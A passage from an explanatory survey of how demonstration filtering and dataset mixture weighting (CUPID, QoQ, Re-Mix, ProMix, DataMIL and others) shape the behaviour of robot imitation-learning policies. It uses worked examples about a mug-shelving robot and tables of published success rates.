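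The variant CUPID-Quality gives half its weight to a separate quality measure that penalises demonstrations whose frames have extreme influence on the robot's actions. It achieved the highest success rates on robomimic and beat the oracle in three of five comparisons. On Transport, it outperformed the official diffusion policy while using less than a third of the demonstrations.

CUPID did less well in an outside test by Sojib and colleagues, where filtering with it gave worse results than not filtering, while filtering with DemInf gave better results. The number of demonstrations kept may partly explain such differences, since CUPID ranks demonstrations but doesn't set a cutoff.

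Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, found the same mismatch between labels and success in much larger policies. They adapted CUPID to π0, a vision-language-action model, and cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks from an estimated 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. Subsets with higher quality scores again did not give the best success rates. On six real tasks with 25 trials each, they compared four training sets:

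| Training set | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All 720 demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two thirds chosen by ATHENA | 68.0% |
| Two thirds chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds chosen by expert-defined quality | 47.3% |

Influence-based selection passes the random-subset test here, while selection by expert-defined quality does not.

### Sliding a bin and pulling out a book

CUPID reports two experiments on a real arm that give better evidence about behaviour than success rates alone. In the first, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slid the bin into place, and 40 first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. Before running the policy, the researchers made sliding unreliable by changing the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see.

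A policy trained on the original mix slid the bin and failed in every trial. After selection with CUPID, the robot used pick-and-place more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of 25 trials. Demo-SCORE could not rank the demonstrations because its classifier needs some successes to compare with the failures. DemInf and CUPID-Quality rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, and the policies trained on their selections kept sliding the bin. The quality measure that helped on robomimic therefore removed most of CUPID's advantage on this task.

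The derivation does not fully explain why CUPID worked. When every rollout fails, R is always −1, and the effects of the actions cancel out on average. In the mug example, a fast recording would score −(60 × 2/3 − 40 × 1)/100, which is zero. The result probably depends on the team's substitute for the log-probability, whose terms need not cancel. If so, CUPID lowered the score of any demonstration that resembled the failed rollouts, and pick-and-place moved up the ranking because it was unlike sliding. A third strategy might have moved up for the same reason, even if it was a bad one.

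In the second experiment, the robot had to pull a particular book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, it could pull horizontally, but if another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically or the upper book would fall. The 120 demonstrations contained an accidental pattern:

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

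The team tested the policy only against the white background. The original policy succeeded in 44 percent of trials because it often pulled horizontally against that background, even with a book stacked on top. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that showed horizontal pulls against a white background, and success rose to 84 percent. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present but did not cause them. DemInf and CUPID-Quality favored the horizontal pulls, which were less varied, and produced almost no improvement.

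### Influence on a chosen set of demonstrations

Running a robot 100 times is expensive, and an engineer can avoid it by recording a few examples of the desired behaviour instead. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, estimate how much each training demonstration would help a policy predict the actions in these validation demonstrations. Their method, QoQ, scores each training frame as:

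score(s, a) = max g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a)

The maximum is over all validation frames, and g is the gradient of the log-probability, scaled to length one. QoQ leaves out the Hessian, so the score measures how similar the two gradients are. A demonstration's score is the average of its frames' scores.

Taking the maximum matters because most validation frames are unrelated to any given training frame. Suppose one of ten validation frames shows the gripper closing. A training frame with a similarity of 0.9 to that frame and 0 to the other nine has an average similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.9. Another training frame, with a similarity of 0.2 to all ten, has an average and a maximum of 0.2, so it ranks above the first by average but below it by maximum. When Lee and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average in a real grasping task, QoQ selected fewer good demonstrations and the policy did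 worse.

The same formula can give training demonstrations a high score even if their style appears only once in the validation set. If one of the mug company's ten validation recordings used the left arm, left-arm training recordings could rank highly although the other nine validation recordings used the right.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues mixed 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations of the Can task and used ten successful ones for validation. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for the best alternative, which retrieved demonstrations with similar motion in the camera images. On a real arm with 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana, the rates were 86.7 and 56.7 percent. Both times, the team gave QoQ the number of successful demonstrations to keep, which a company might not know. The team also left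 DemInf, Demo-SCORE, CUPID and random subsets out of the main comparisons.

A third task had no failed demonstrations. The training data showed the robot moving a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, while the ten validation demonstrations specified the target task by showing it moving a banana. QoQ kept half of the 80 training demonstrations, and the policy moved the banana successfully in 93.3 percent of trials.

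For the Can task, Lee and colleagues cut the part of the validation demonstrations where the arm reaches for the can, because successful and failed attempts share it. The cut makes sense for spotting failures, but it means QoQ did not directly compare demonstrations by how the arm reached for the can.

QoQ can also use rollouts for validation. In a cabinet-opening task, the team ran the original policy 20 times and got five successes and 15 failures. They scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. A policy trained on the demonstrations selected with these scores opened the cabinet more often than one trained on all the data.

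### How the success test can reverse a ranking

The three methods ask for different kinds of decision:

| Method | Rollouts used to select data | What an engineer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | 400 in simulation, 100–125 on a real robot | The success test and the starting conditions |
| CUPID | 100 in simulation, 25 on a real robot | The success test and the starting conditions |
| QoQ | Usually none, 20 in one experiment | The validation demonstrations |

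To see how much the success test matters, suppose the mug company adds the words "without touching the glass". It doesn't need to record or run anything new. Someone watches the same 100 rollouts again and marks them by the stricter test:

| Robot's style | Rollouts | Mug on shelf | Mug on shelf, glass untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 57 | 14 |
| Slow | 40 | 32 | 29 |

Successes minus failures are now −32 for the fast style and 18 for the slow one. The CUPID scores become:

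Ψ(fast) = (−32 × 2/3 − 18 × 1)/100 = −0.39

Ψ(slow) = (32 × 1 + 18 × 1.5)/100 = 0.59

Under the first test, a fast recording scores 0.12 and a slow one −0.18, so the company would delete slow recordings first. Under the second, it would start with the fast ones. If it kept only the favoured style, the first test would produce a robot that gets the mug onto the shelf 95 percent of the time but usually brushes the glass. The second would produce a slower robot that drops more mugs but leaves the glass untouched far more often.

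The stricter test makes no difference under some starting conditions. If the company runs its robot at an empty shelf, no rollout can touch a glass, so both tests give the same scores and the fast recordings rank first. Similarly, if the team in the bin experiment had run its rollouts with the original bin, on which sliding was presumably reliable, the rollouts would have given CUPID no basis for favouring pick-and-place.

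A demonstration that helps the robot with one task can make it worse at another, so a company with several tasks also has to decide how to weigh them. ATHENA ranks each demonstration by its effect on the task it demonstrates and by its effect on all the others, then multiplies the two, so a demonstration needs to do reasonably well on both. A company that cared mainly about one task would want a different formula.

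### Is this objective still hidden?

These methods look like ordinary optimisation of a stated goal. CUPID's formula contains the return R, and the paper states that the aim is to maximise it. To that extent the objection is right, and the argument's fourth premise, that people rarely state the selection criterion as an objective, fails. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents this approach as a way to interpret policies, because it traces a robot's failures to particular demonstrations. An engineer who knows which demonstrations these are can inspect the effects of the success test much more easily than those of a smoothness score.

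The objection is weaker for anything the success test leaves out. The starting conditions affect the ranking as much as R does, but they appear in the formula only as an average over rollouts, and a company may see them as a detail of its test setup. In QoQ, the objective is a set of ten recordings, which also contain the pace, grip and route of whoever made them.

Filtering demonstrations with a clearly written success test can still introduce preferences that nobody wrote down. Chen and colleagues wanted a robot that picks up strawberries reliably, and their filter favoured approaching them from the side. The demonstrations it discarded had all passed the test too. The filter used the test to measure how well the robot copied each strategy, and that result depends on the robot. In their peg-insertion task, for example, two of the scripted strategies sometimes blocked the overhead camera's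 view of the peg. With a second camera, the same demonstrations might have been good training data.

### What filtering can remove

Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE may reduce the range of states the policy can handle. For example, a robot that has learned to approach strawberries only from the side may have no other way to reach them when a bowl blocks its path. Chen and colleagues recommend Demo-SCORE for the final stage of training and advise against using it in pretraining, where variety may be more useful.

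Filtering short segments instead of whole episodes could preserve a useful movement from a demonstration that also contains a poor grip. When the team filtered segments on the Square task, average success was 93.4 percent, close to the 94.4 percent for whole episodes. The team did not measure the range of behaviour that remained after filtering.

The greater risk is that conditions change after the filtering. If sliding works with the original bin and an engineer deletes the 40 pick-and-place demonstrations as unnecessary, the robot will probably pass its tests. If the weight in the bin later shifts and sliding stops working, the engineer can't recover pick-and-place by selecting again, because the remaining data contains only sliding. The engineer would need a backup of the deleted recordings or would have to pay operators to make new ones.

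## Mixing datasets from many laboratories

The mug-shelving company's thousand recordings are too few to train a large network, so it borrows data from other laboratories. Those laboratories used different robots, recorded different tasks and had different standards for which recordings to keep. The company must then decide how much weight to give each source in training. That decision could determine which tasks its robot does well, even if the company only means to keep the largest collection from dominating the others.

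### Three collections and their habits

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) pools datasets that many groups had already recorded for their own purposes. It covers 22 embodiments, or robot bodies, from 21 institutions, according to *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA* (2025). By the time *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open vision-language-action model trained on OXE, the pool held more than 70 datasets and two million episodes.

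The datasets in the pool were filtered by very different standards, and they also differ in the actions they include. A robot collected the Kuka dataset on its own, and the dataset's creators then kept the successful attempts, including clumsy grasps that worked. Hejna and colleagues describe the dataset as mostly grasps by suboptimal policies. The Jaco dataset has only three possible actions, and the robot in the Cable Routing dataset never uses its gripper.

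BridgeData V2, which Homer Walke and colleagues released in 2023, is part of OXE but much more uniform. It has about 50,000 teleoperated demonstrations on one small arm, the WidowX, many of them in toy kitchens. In one of its sink scenes, every demonstration starts with the gripper directly above the object. This seems to have affected policies trained on the data. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) reports that its policy, also called Octo, put an eggplant in a pot in nine of ten trials. The OpenVLA team rebuilt the sink and started the gripper at a fixed point from which it had to reach sideways first. Octo then succeeded in one of ten trials, and in five when the gripper started above the eggplant. The team attributes the lower success rate to the starting position and to changes in lighting, camera placement and objects.

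DROID, released in 2024, uses the larger Franka arm with a wrist camera and was designed to include more varied scenes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured its diversity and found it still several orders of magnitude lower than that of the image datasets used to train vision models.

### Weights set by hand

The first models trained on OXE, called RT-X, used 12 of its datasets with weights that Hejna and colleagues attribute to expert intuition. Octo used 25. To choose them, Ghosh and colleagues removed datasets without images or with a different style of arm control, and then those they considered too repetitive, too low in resolution or too niche. They sorted the rest into "more diverse" and "less diverse", doubled the weight of the more diverse group, and then reduced the weight of a few datasets with many repetitive episodes.

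The OpenVLA team reused Octo's weights and added some newer datasets. The table shows the main entries in the two published mixtures.

| Dataset | Octo | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Fractal (the RT-1 robot) | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Kuka | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Bridge | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| BC-Z | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| Stanford Hydra | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| FMB | Not used | 7.1% |
| DROID | Not used | 10.0%, then 0% |
| Jaco Play | 0.6% | 0.4% |

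To protect the final model's quality, the OpenVLA team set DROID's weight to zero for the last third of training, because the model was still predicting DROID's actions poorly. In effect, this favoured the datasets the model could already fit, though the team thought a larger weight or a larger model might be needed to fit data as varied as DROID's.

Ghosh and colleagues tested Octo, the policy trained on their mixture, on four WidowX tasks with ten trials each. It succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a policy trained on the RT-X mixture and 43 percent for one trained on Bridge alone. Octo's mixture also contains more datasets than RT-X's, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the dataset weights. Other design choices can matter more. OpenVLA succeeded in 71 percent of trials on the Bridge robot and Octo in 20 percent, although most of their dataset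 weights have the same origin.

Later work also reuses hand-set weights. *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* (2026) builds its OXE mixture mainly from the Octo and OpenVLA mixtures. A few people therefore had a lot of influence. Karl Pertsch, for example, led data curation for Octo and is an author of both OpenVLA and Re-Mix, a method that replaces hand-set weights with learned ones.

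### Three meanings of equal weight

Suppose the mug company has 1,000 episodes of 200 time steps each. It borrows 3,000 episodes of 600 steps each from a laboratory whose operators work a third as fast. The company's own data contains 200,000 steps, and the borrowed data contains 1.8 million. "Equal weight" could mean any of the three rows below.

| What counts equally | Company's share of training | Laboratory's share |
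|---|---|---|
| Each time step | 10% | 90% |
| Each episode | 25% | 75% |
| Each source | 50% | 50% |

Small technical choices can move the company from one row to another. Ghosh and colleagues randomly sampled at most 100 steps from each episode so that very long episodes would not dominate. With the same cap, counting the remaining steps equally would raise the company's share from 10 percent to 25. Its share in the third row depends on what counts as a source. If the laboratory had published its recordings as four datasets, one for each room, the company's share would fall from 50 percent to 20.

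Whether the shares change what the robot does can depend on the kitchen it works in. Suppose the company's operators lift mugs directly and the laboratory's operators regrasp them. In a kitchen that looks equally like both, a policy that fits the mixture perfectly would lift directly 10, 25 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the row. In the company's own kitchen, it would always lift directly, whatever the laboratory's weight, because the camera images there match only the company's recordings.

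This limits how far the implicit objective applies to whole datasets. Weighting sources equally, instead of time steps, makes each company frame count nine times as much as a laboratory frame, which implies a reward of log 9, or 2.2, for behaving like the company's operators. But part of that reward is for being in the company's kitchen, and a robot can't choose where it starts. The weights can still matter in familiar kitchens when the network is too small, or trains too briefly, to fit every source.

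### What recent models disclose

*Rho* (2026) explicitly prioritizes data from two-armed robots, which make up most of its robot data, because the model is meant mainly for two-armed work. It uses fixed source weights chosen to balance the size of each dataset against coverage of different robots. Demonstrations make up 90 percent of the mixture, and images with text make up the rest.

A table in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) lists shares for eight kinds of data, including 74.2 percent for robot manipulation, 7.5 percent for navigation and 6.0 percent for first-person human video. It does not break down the manipulation share by robot or task.

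*OpenWAM* (2026) gives each source a budget in hours and spreads it across the smaller datasets within that source. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) pools about 2.4 million trajectories, removes corrupted or very short ones, and samples uniformly from the rest. The paper acknowledges that this gives the largest sources the most influence on training. In *VLA Foundry* (2026), a software framework, the user sets the sampling weights. Its example gives half of each batch to a task about moving fruit into a bin and a quarter each to tasks with an apple and a red pepper.

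Published percentages can also mislead. The Moxin team says it followed a recipe similar to OpenVLA's, but lists Jaco Play at 4.94 percent and Fractal at 1.34 percent, compared with OpenVLA's 0.4 and 12.7 percent. This may be because Moxin's figures are multipliers for each dataset's size, rescaled to add up to 100. Jaco Play's figure is exactly twice the figure for the Austin SAILOR dataset, as Octo's doubling rule would produce. If the figures are multipliers, a reader would also need the dataset sizes to work out how much of the training data came from each one.

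### Re-Mix and the worst excess loss

Re-Mix, from Hejna and colleagues, learns the weights instead. One way to do this would be to give the most weight to the source with the highest loss, but that source might just be noisy. Re-Mix therefore uses the *excess loss*, the difference between a policy's loss on a source and that of a reference policy:

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ [ Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref) ]

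αᵢ is the weight of source i, and the weights sum to one. Lᵢ(θ) is the cloning loss of the policy being trained, and Lᵢ(ref) is the loss of a reference policy trained beforehand with each source weighted by size. At each step, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce the weighted sum and moves weight towards the sources where Lᵢ(θ) most exceeds Lᵢ(ref). Hejna and colleagues average the weights over the run, discard this policy, and train a new one with the averaged weights.

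An example from *ProMix*, a version of the method that needs less compute, shows why the reference policy matters. On source A, the reference and the new policy both have a loss of 0.90 because the demonstrations are too noisy to predict any better. On source B, the reference has a loss of 0.50 and the new policy 0.60. Ranking by loss alone would put all the weight on A, where no policy can improve. Re-Mix instead uses the new policy's excess loss over the reference, which is zero on A and 0.10 on B, so it shifts weight to B.

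The actions also need a common scale. Hejna and colleagues mixed real Bridge data with a copy whose actions were random. Re-Mix gave the random data 16 percent of the weight when they normalised both sets to the same mean and spread, but 94 percent when they only rescaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1.

They then applied Re-Mix to 11 of the RT-X datasets. Following the formula for the implicit objective, the last two columns below show the logarithm of the ratio of each weight to the dataset's share of the time steps.

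| Dataset | Share by size | RT-X experts | Re-Mix | Implied reward, experts | Implied reward, Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% | −0.42 | 0.04 |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% | 0.01 | −0.72 |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% | 0.19 | 1.56 |
| Jaco | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.88 | −0.73 |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.29 | −0.77 |

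The experts raised the weight of small datasets, perhaps so that these would still influence training. Re-Mix lowered the weight of Jaco and Cable Routing, which are easy to fit, and more than quadrupled that of Toto. Hejna and colleagues suspect that Toto's weight rose because its actions have an unusual distribution, and they say such increases are not necessarily desirable.

Policies trained with Re-Mix's weights nevertheless had an average success rate 38 percentage points higher than those trained with data weighted by size, and 32 points higher than those trained with the experts' weights. These tests used ten trials per task on two robots, with a few local demonstrations added to the training data. One of the largest gains was in flipping a bowl, perhaps because the Toto dataset contains similar pouring motions. When the team cut the data to a quarter of its size, policies succeeded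 82.5 percent of the time with Re-Mix's selection, 52.5 percent with the experts' and 37.5 percent with a cut in proportion to size, which is the closest of the three to a random subset.

Re-Mix requires two extra rounds of training on all the data. *ProMix* finds the weights with a small network in 11 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 192 for a full search with a seven-billion-parameter model. It also adds a term that stops the weights from collapsing onto one source. For fixed excess losses g, the best weights are proportional to exp(g/λ), where λ sets the strength of that term. This has the same form as w = exp(r/β) in the derivation of the implicit objective, with excess loss as the reward. That reward measures how much the policy still has to learn from a source but doesn't reflect whether anyone needs the task.

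Hejna and colleagues optimized for the worst case because they wanted a policy for tasks that had not yet been specified. They also had to choose how to divide the data into sources, and they treated each RT-X dataset as one source but divided Bridge into 32 scenes.

### Selecting data for a target task

*DataMIL* (2025) starts from a task that the user names. It relies on datamodels, which predict how well a policy will perform from the list of data it trained on. In the usual linear form, the prediction for a training set S is:

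performance(S) ≈ b + Σ_{i in S} βᵢ

Here b is a constant and βᵢ is the estimated contribution of item i. The user keeps the items with the largest contributions. Estimating these by training many policies on different subsets would take a great deal of compute, so DataMIL uses gradients to trace how changes to the training data affect the result. This still takes several times as much compute as training one policy on everything. The mug company could use DataMIL to select borrowed recordings that help with mugs, but the same selection might be useless for wiping tables.

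TUCO, the method from Zhu and colleagues for adding simulated demonstrations to real ones, also starts from a target task. Like CUPID, it uses influence functions to give each demonstration i a utility qᵢ, which is high if the demonstration makes successful rollouts more likely. To limit redundancy, TUCO takes each demonstration's effects on the rollouts, removes the part that follows the returns, and calls what remains its coverage. It picks demonstrations one at a time by the score:

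z(qᵢ) + 0.2 · z(Δᵢ)

Δᵢ is how much new coverage demonstration i would add to those already chosen, and z puts both quantities on the same scale. The coverage measure ignores sign. Suppose one demonstration helps only the first five of ten successful rollouts, and another helps only the last five by the same amount. Their coverage vectors are exact opposites, so after choosing the first, TUCO treats the second like a duplicate. The small factor of 0.2 limits how much this harms the selection.

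Zhu and colleagues used ten real demonstrations and 600 of 1,200 simulated ones for each of three tasks on a physical robot. The table shows success rates over 40 trials per task.

| Training data | Peg | Stack cube | Cupcake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Real and all simulated | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
| Real and random half | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
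| Real and half chosen by DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| Real and half chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Real and half chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

Zhu and colleagues used successful rollouts from an earlier policy as the real demonstrations, and also used them to score the simulated data. Because all of these rollouts succeeded, every return was 1, and a simulated demonstration scored well if it supported the way the robot had succeeded in them. A different set of ten successful rollouts could have produced a different selection.

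*SCIZOR* (2025) needs no target task. It discards individual transitions (pairs of observations and actions) if a network predicts too little progress through the demonstrated task, or if they are near-duplicates of patterns that appear too often. The transitions it removes for lack of progress are mainly slow movements, failed manipulation and pauses, so it favours speed as well as competence. Its designers chose that definition of progress, and the user sets how much to delete.

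### How merged datasets teach shortcuts

A policy trained on several sources can learn to recognise the source and ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge. In the simulated test, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in the RT-1 data. The researchers call this shortcut learning, because the policies rely on scene features irrelevant to the task.

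They trace the problem to fragmentation. Each dataset in OXE shows a narrow range of scenes, and scenes from different datasets barely overlap. If u is the task and v is the camera's viewpoint, the strength of the accidental link between them is:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u; v) / [ H(u) + H(v) ]

I is mutual information and H is entropy, as in DemInf. With two equally weighted datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, either variable identifies the dataset, so I is exactly 1 bit. The formula then becomes:

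Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. But I is still 1 bit, and one can still tell from the viewpoint which four tasks are possible. The link between task and viewpoint can be removed completely only if the datasets overlap. Ī is zero if both datasets have the same tasks and viewpoints in the same proportions.

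Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with π0. They fine-tuned the model on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. A person judged which task the robot did, and a "shortcut degree" of 1 means it always did the task associated with the viewpoint.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut degree | Success with viewpoints swapped |
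|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

The third object linked the datasets, because the viewpoint no longer determined the instruction. More variety can also make performance worse. In a simulated experiment, the team went from 2 viewpoints to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations dropped to zero.

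Choosing better weights may therefore not be enough for the mug company. If its own recordings all show mugs in a white kitchen and the borrowed ones all show table wiping in a grey one, the robot may learn to wipe whatever it sees in a grey kitchen. Reducing the laboratory's share from 90 to 50 percent leaves that pattern in place. Adding a few recordings of mugs in the grey kitchen and wiping in the white one would break it.

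Adding data from more robots can also lower success. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), success fell to 73.8 percent when the researchers added data from other real robots to OXE, and to 72.1 percent when they added simulated data too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a contrary case, LingBot-VLA, whose makers report steady gains as its pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The survey also reports that data from other robots and places helped π0.5 work in unfamiliar homes. According to Xing and colleagues, the makers of π0.5 largely avoided OXE and deliberately varied some factors while holding others fixed.

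They also read Re-Mix's weights as evidence for their theory, because Re-Mix lowered the weight of fragmented datasets such as Kuka and raised the weight of Toto, which is more cohesive. Hejna and colleagues attribute the same weights to action quality and to Toto's unusual actions. We can't tell from the weights alone which explanation is right.

### Priorities or a correction for repetition

Mixture weights can be seen as a correction for repetitive data. Octo reduced some weights explicitly for this reason. *ProMix* provides a test of this view. Table wiping, one of its seven tasks, accounts for half of its roughly 9,500 episodes. Average success was 68.4 percent when all tasks had equal training shares and 64.1 percent when shares followed dataset size. The five tasks with separately reported results all did worse with size-based shares. The paper's averages imply that the other two,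 table wiping and mug manipulation, also fell, from about 80 to 75 percent, although together they had 65 percent of the episodes. If weights simply set priorities, those two should have improved.

Re-Mix's result on Bridge is also consistent with this view. With all 50,000 demonstrations, learned weights and size-based weights performed about equally, probably because the network could fit every scene with either set of weights.

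The learned mixture in *ProMix* supports the opposite view. All five of the separately reported tasks improved over equal shares, with peg insertion rising from 51 to 72 percent. But by the same arithmetic, the average for table wiping and mug manipulation fell from 80 to about 75 percent. Even if that drop is partly noise, a method designed to improve the worst-performing task allows such losses, which makes it a poor choice for a company whose business is wiping tables.

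The priority is even clearer when someone names a target task. For the mug company, DataMIL could rank the same borrowed recordings differently depending on whether the target task involved mugs or tables, and repetition in the data would not explain the difference. Rho's makers say they favour two-armed work, so the premise that people rarely state their criterion as an objective does not hold for that mixture.

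These experiments mostly measure which tasks a robot can do and provide little evidence about how it does them. To study that, researchers would need data from two laboratories that do the same task differently in similar rooms, and would have to test a robot trained on several mixtures of that data. Even correcting for repetition requires someone to decide which recordings count as the same. If the company treats a direct lift and a regrasp as two recordings of one task, it may delete the regrasps as duplicates.

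## Detours, pauses and recoveries in teleoperated data

A company that records its own demonstrations has to judge each one as well as whole datasets. The simplest rule is to keep every successful demonstration. Stricter rules also depend on how the robot moved, and tend to count pauses, detours and repeated attempts as waste. These are often wasteful, but some show the robot how to find an object or recover from a mistake.

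### How equipment causes detours

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* attributes many detours to the equipment rather than the operator's skill. The Maniformer team published the study, which draws on more than 200,000 hours of collection, in November 2026 on a website of the robot maker AgiBot. The team's organisation collects such data, so it has an interest in showing that careful collection is worthwhile.

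One cause is latency. An operator steers by watching video of the robot, and the video shows the result of a command only after a delay:

T_total = T_control + T_processing + max(T_part) + T_video

The delay in teleoperation is the total time needed to send the command, process it, move the slowest body part the task needs, and return the picture. A fast arm therefore helps little if the task also needs a slow gripper. In a simulated test, operators took about 13 seconds on average to reach a 2-centimetre target. They took 26 seconds with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay and 62 seconds with 800, because they overshot, waited for the picture and corrected. Each condition had only ten trials, but the increase is large.

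Limited workspace is another cause. The team simulated 25 two-armed robots to compare how many positions an arm can reach with how many directions its tool can point there. At best, a humanoid's arm reached 55 percent of a vertical slice through its shoulder but covered only 41 percent of the tool directions. For table-mounted arms, the figures were 91 and 75 percent. When an operator needs to point the tool in a direction the arm can't manage, they have to shift the robot's body first, and the recording includes that shift.

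Mode switching adds pauses. If one hand controller drives the base, waist, head and arms in turn, the others stop while the operator moves one. Some controllers also make the operator disengage, bring their hand back to a comfortable position and engage again. These experiments make the team's explanation plausible, but they measured reach and completion time, so they don't show how many pauses in the 200,000 hours came from each cause.

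### Which of these movements a policy copies

To test how pauses and detours in demonstrations affect the trained policy, the Maniformer team fine-tuned π0.5 on a task in which the right arm moves a block and then the left arm does the same. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, replacing 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. On average, the replacements had 33 percent longer wrist paths and about 1.8 times the joint jerk of the clean demonstrations.

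| Average | Measured in | 0% detours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path (m) | Demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path (m) | Policy's rollouts | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Demonstrations | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Joint jerk (rad/s³) | Policy's rollouts | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time to final release (s) | Policy's rollouts | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

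Between the first mixture and the last, the demonstrations' average path grew by 21.5 centimetres and the policy's by 19.4, about 90 percent as much. The policy's jerk increased only about 45 percent as much as the demonstrations'. The robot also took 29 percent longer to finish, with nearly half of that slowdown already present when a fifth of the data contained detours.

This is some of the most direct evidence that policies reproduce differences between demonstrations roughly in proportion to their share of the data. Every policy was trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the amount of data can't explain the result. The result also suggests that scoring demonstrations for smoothness may target the wrong defect, since training removes much of the roughness anyway, but the policy still takes the longer route.

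Pauses had a less straightforward effect on the robot's motion. At 80 percent detours, the robot sped up and slowed down more often than at zero, with 19.1 speed peaks per metre compared with 10.8, and it reversed direction about three times as often. The number of slow stretches longer than 0.3 seconds did not rise steadily with the share of detours. The policy plans its movements in short chunks, and consecutive chunks differed more in speed and direction. The team suspects, but has not tested, that pauses pair the same scene with several different movements.

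The experiment covers one task and one kind of policy, and the averages have no confidence intervals. But the policy's path got longer with every increase in the share of detours, which would be surprising if it were only chance.

The Maniformer team recommends accepting recordings based on path efficiency, continuity and duration as well as success. It publishes these criteria openly but presents them as advice on data quality. According to the fourth premise of the argument, people usually describe such choices this way.

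### When the detour is the useful part

The same study includes a movement that an efficiency rule could wrongly remove. The team put a block outside the robot's initial view and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators recorded the task under three protocols, and the team ran each resulting policy 30 times.

| What the operator did | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy moved the block successfully |
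|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached at once | 50% | 33% |
| Watched through the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then reached | 100% | 60% |

In the first two protocols, the opening picture looks the same whether the block is on the left or the right. If both positions are equally common, no policy can choose the correct arm from that picture more than 50 percent of the time, however many recordings it trains on. Leaning over brings the block into view before the policy chooses an arm, so it can base the choice on the block's position. The improvement over the second protocol was 47 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 27 to 64.

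An operator who reaches without first leaning to look takes a shorter path, so a rule that favours short paths would probably keep the recordings that teach the robot to guess. The team advises keeping movements that gather information, but path length alone can't distinguish a search from a detour, so a reviewer has to know what the operator was trying to see. As a safeguard, the team suggests letting operators see only what the robot's cameras record and instructing them to look.

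### Why clean successes don't teach recovery

Suppose a mug tips over in 30 of the mug-shelving company's 1,000 recordings, and each time the operator stands it up and finishes the task. An engineer deletes those 30 recordings because they look clumsy. A policy that fitted the remaining data perfectly would never tip a mug, at least in a deterministic environment, so it would never need to recover.

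A trained policy makes small errors and will sometimes tip a mug. None of the remaining frames shows a tipped mug, so the loss contains no term for that situation. The network still outputs a movement, but it extrapolates from upright mugs and may close the gripper where the handle would be if the mug were standing. Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those the policy meets *covariate shift*. By filtering out tipped mugs, the company may get a robot that still tips mugs and can't pick them up afterward.

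A short calculation shows how much recovery can be worth. Let s be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and r the probability that the robot gets back to a position from which it can try again after a failed attempt. If every attempt has the same chance and time is unlimited, the overall probability of success P satisfies:

P = s + (1 − s) r P, so P = s / [1 − (1 − s) r]

If a robot succeeds on 80 percent of its attempts, and can recover from three quarters of its failures and try again, it completes the task 94 percent of the time instead of 80. Recordings that contain a mistake might also teach the robot to make it, which would lower the success rate of each attempt, but that rate would have to fall below 50 percent before the robot did worse than it did at 80 percent without recovery.

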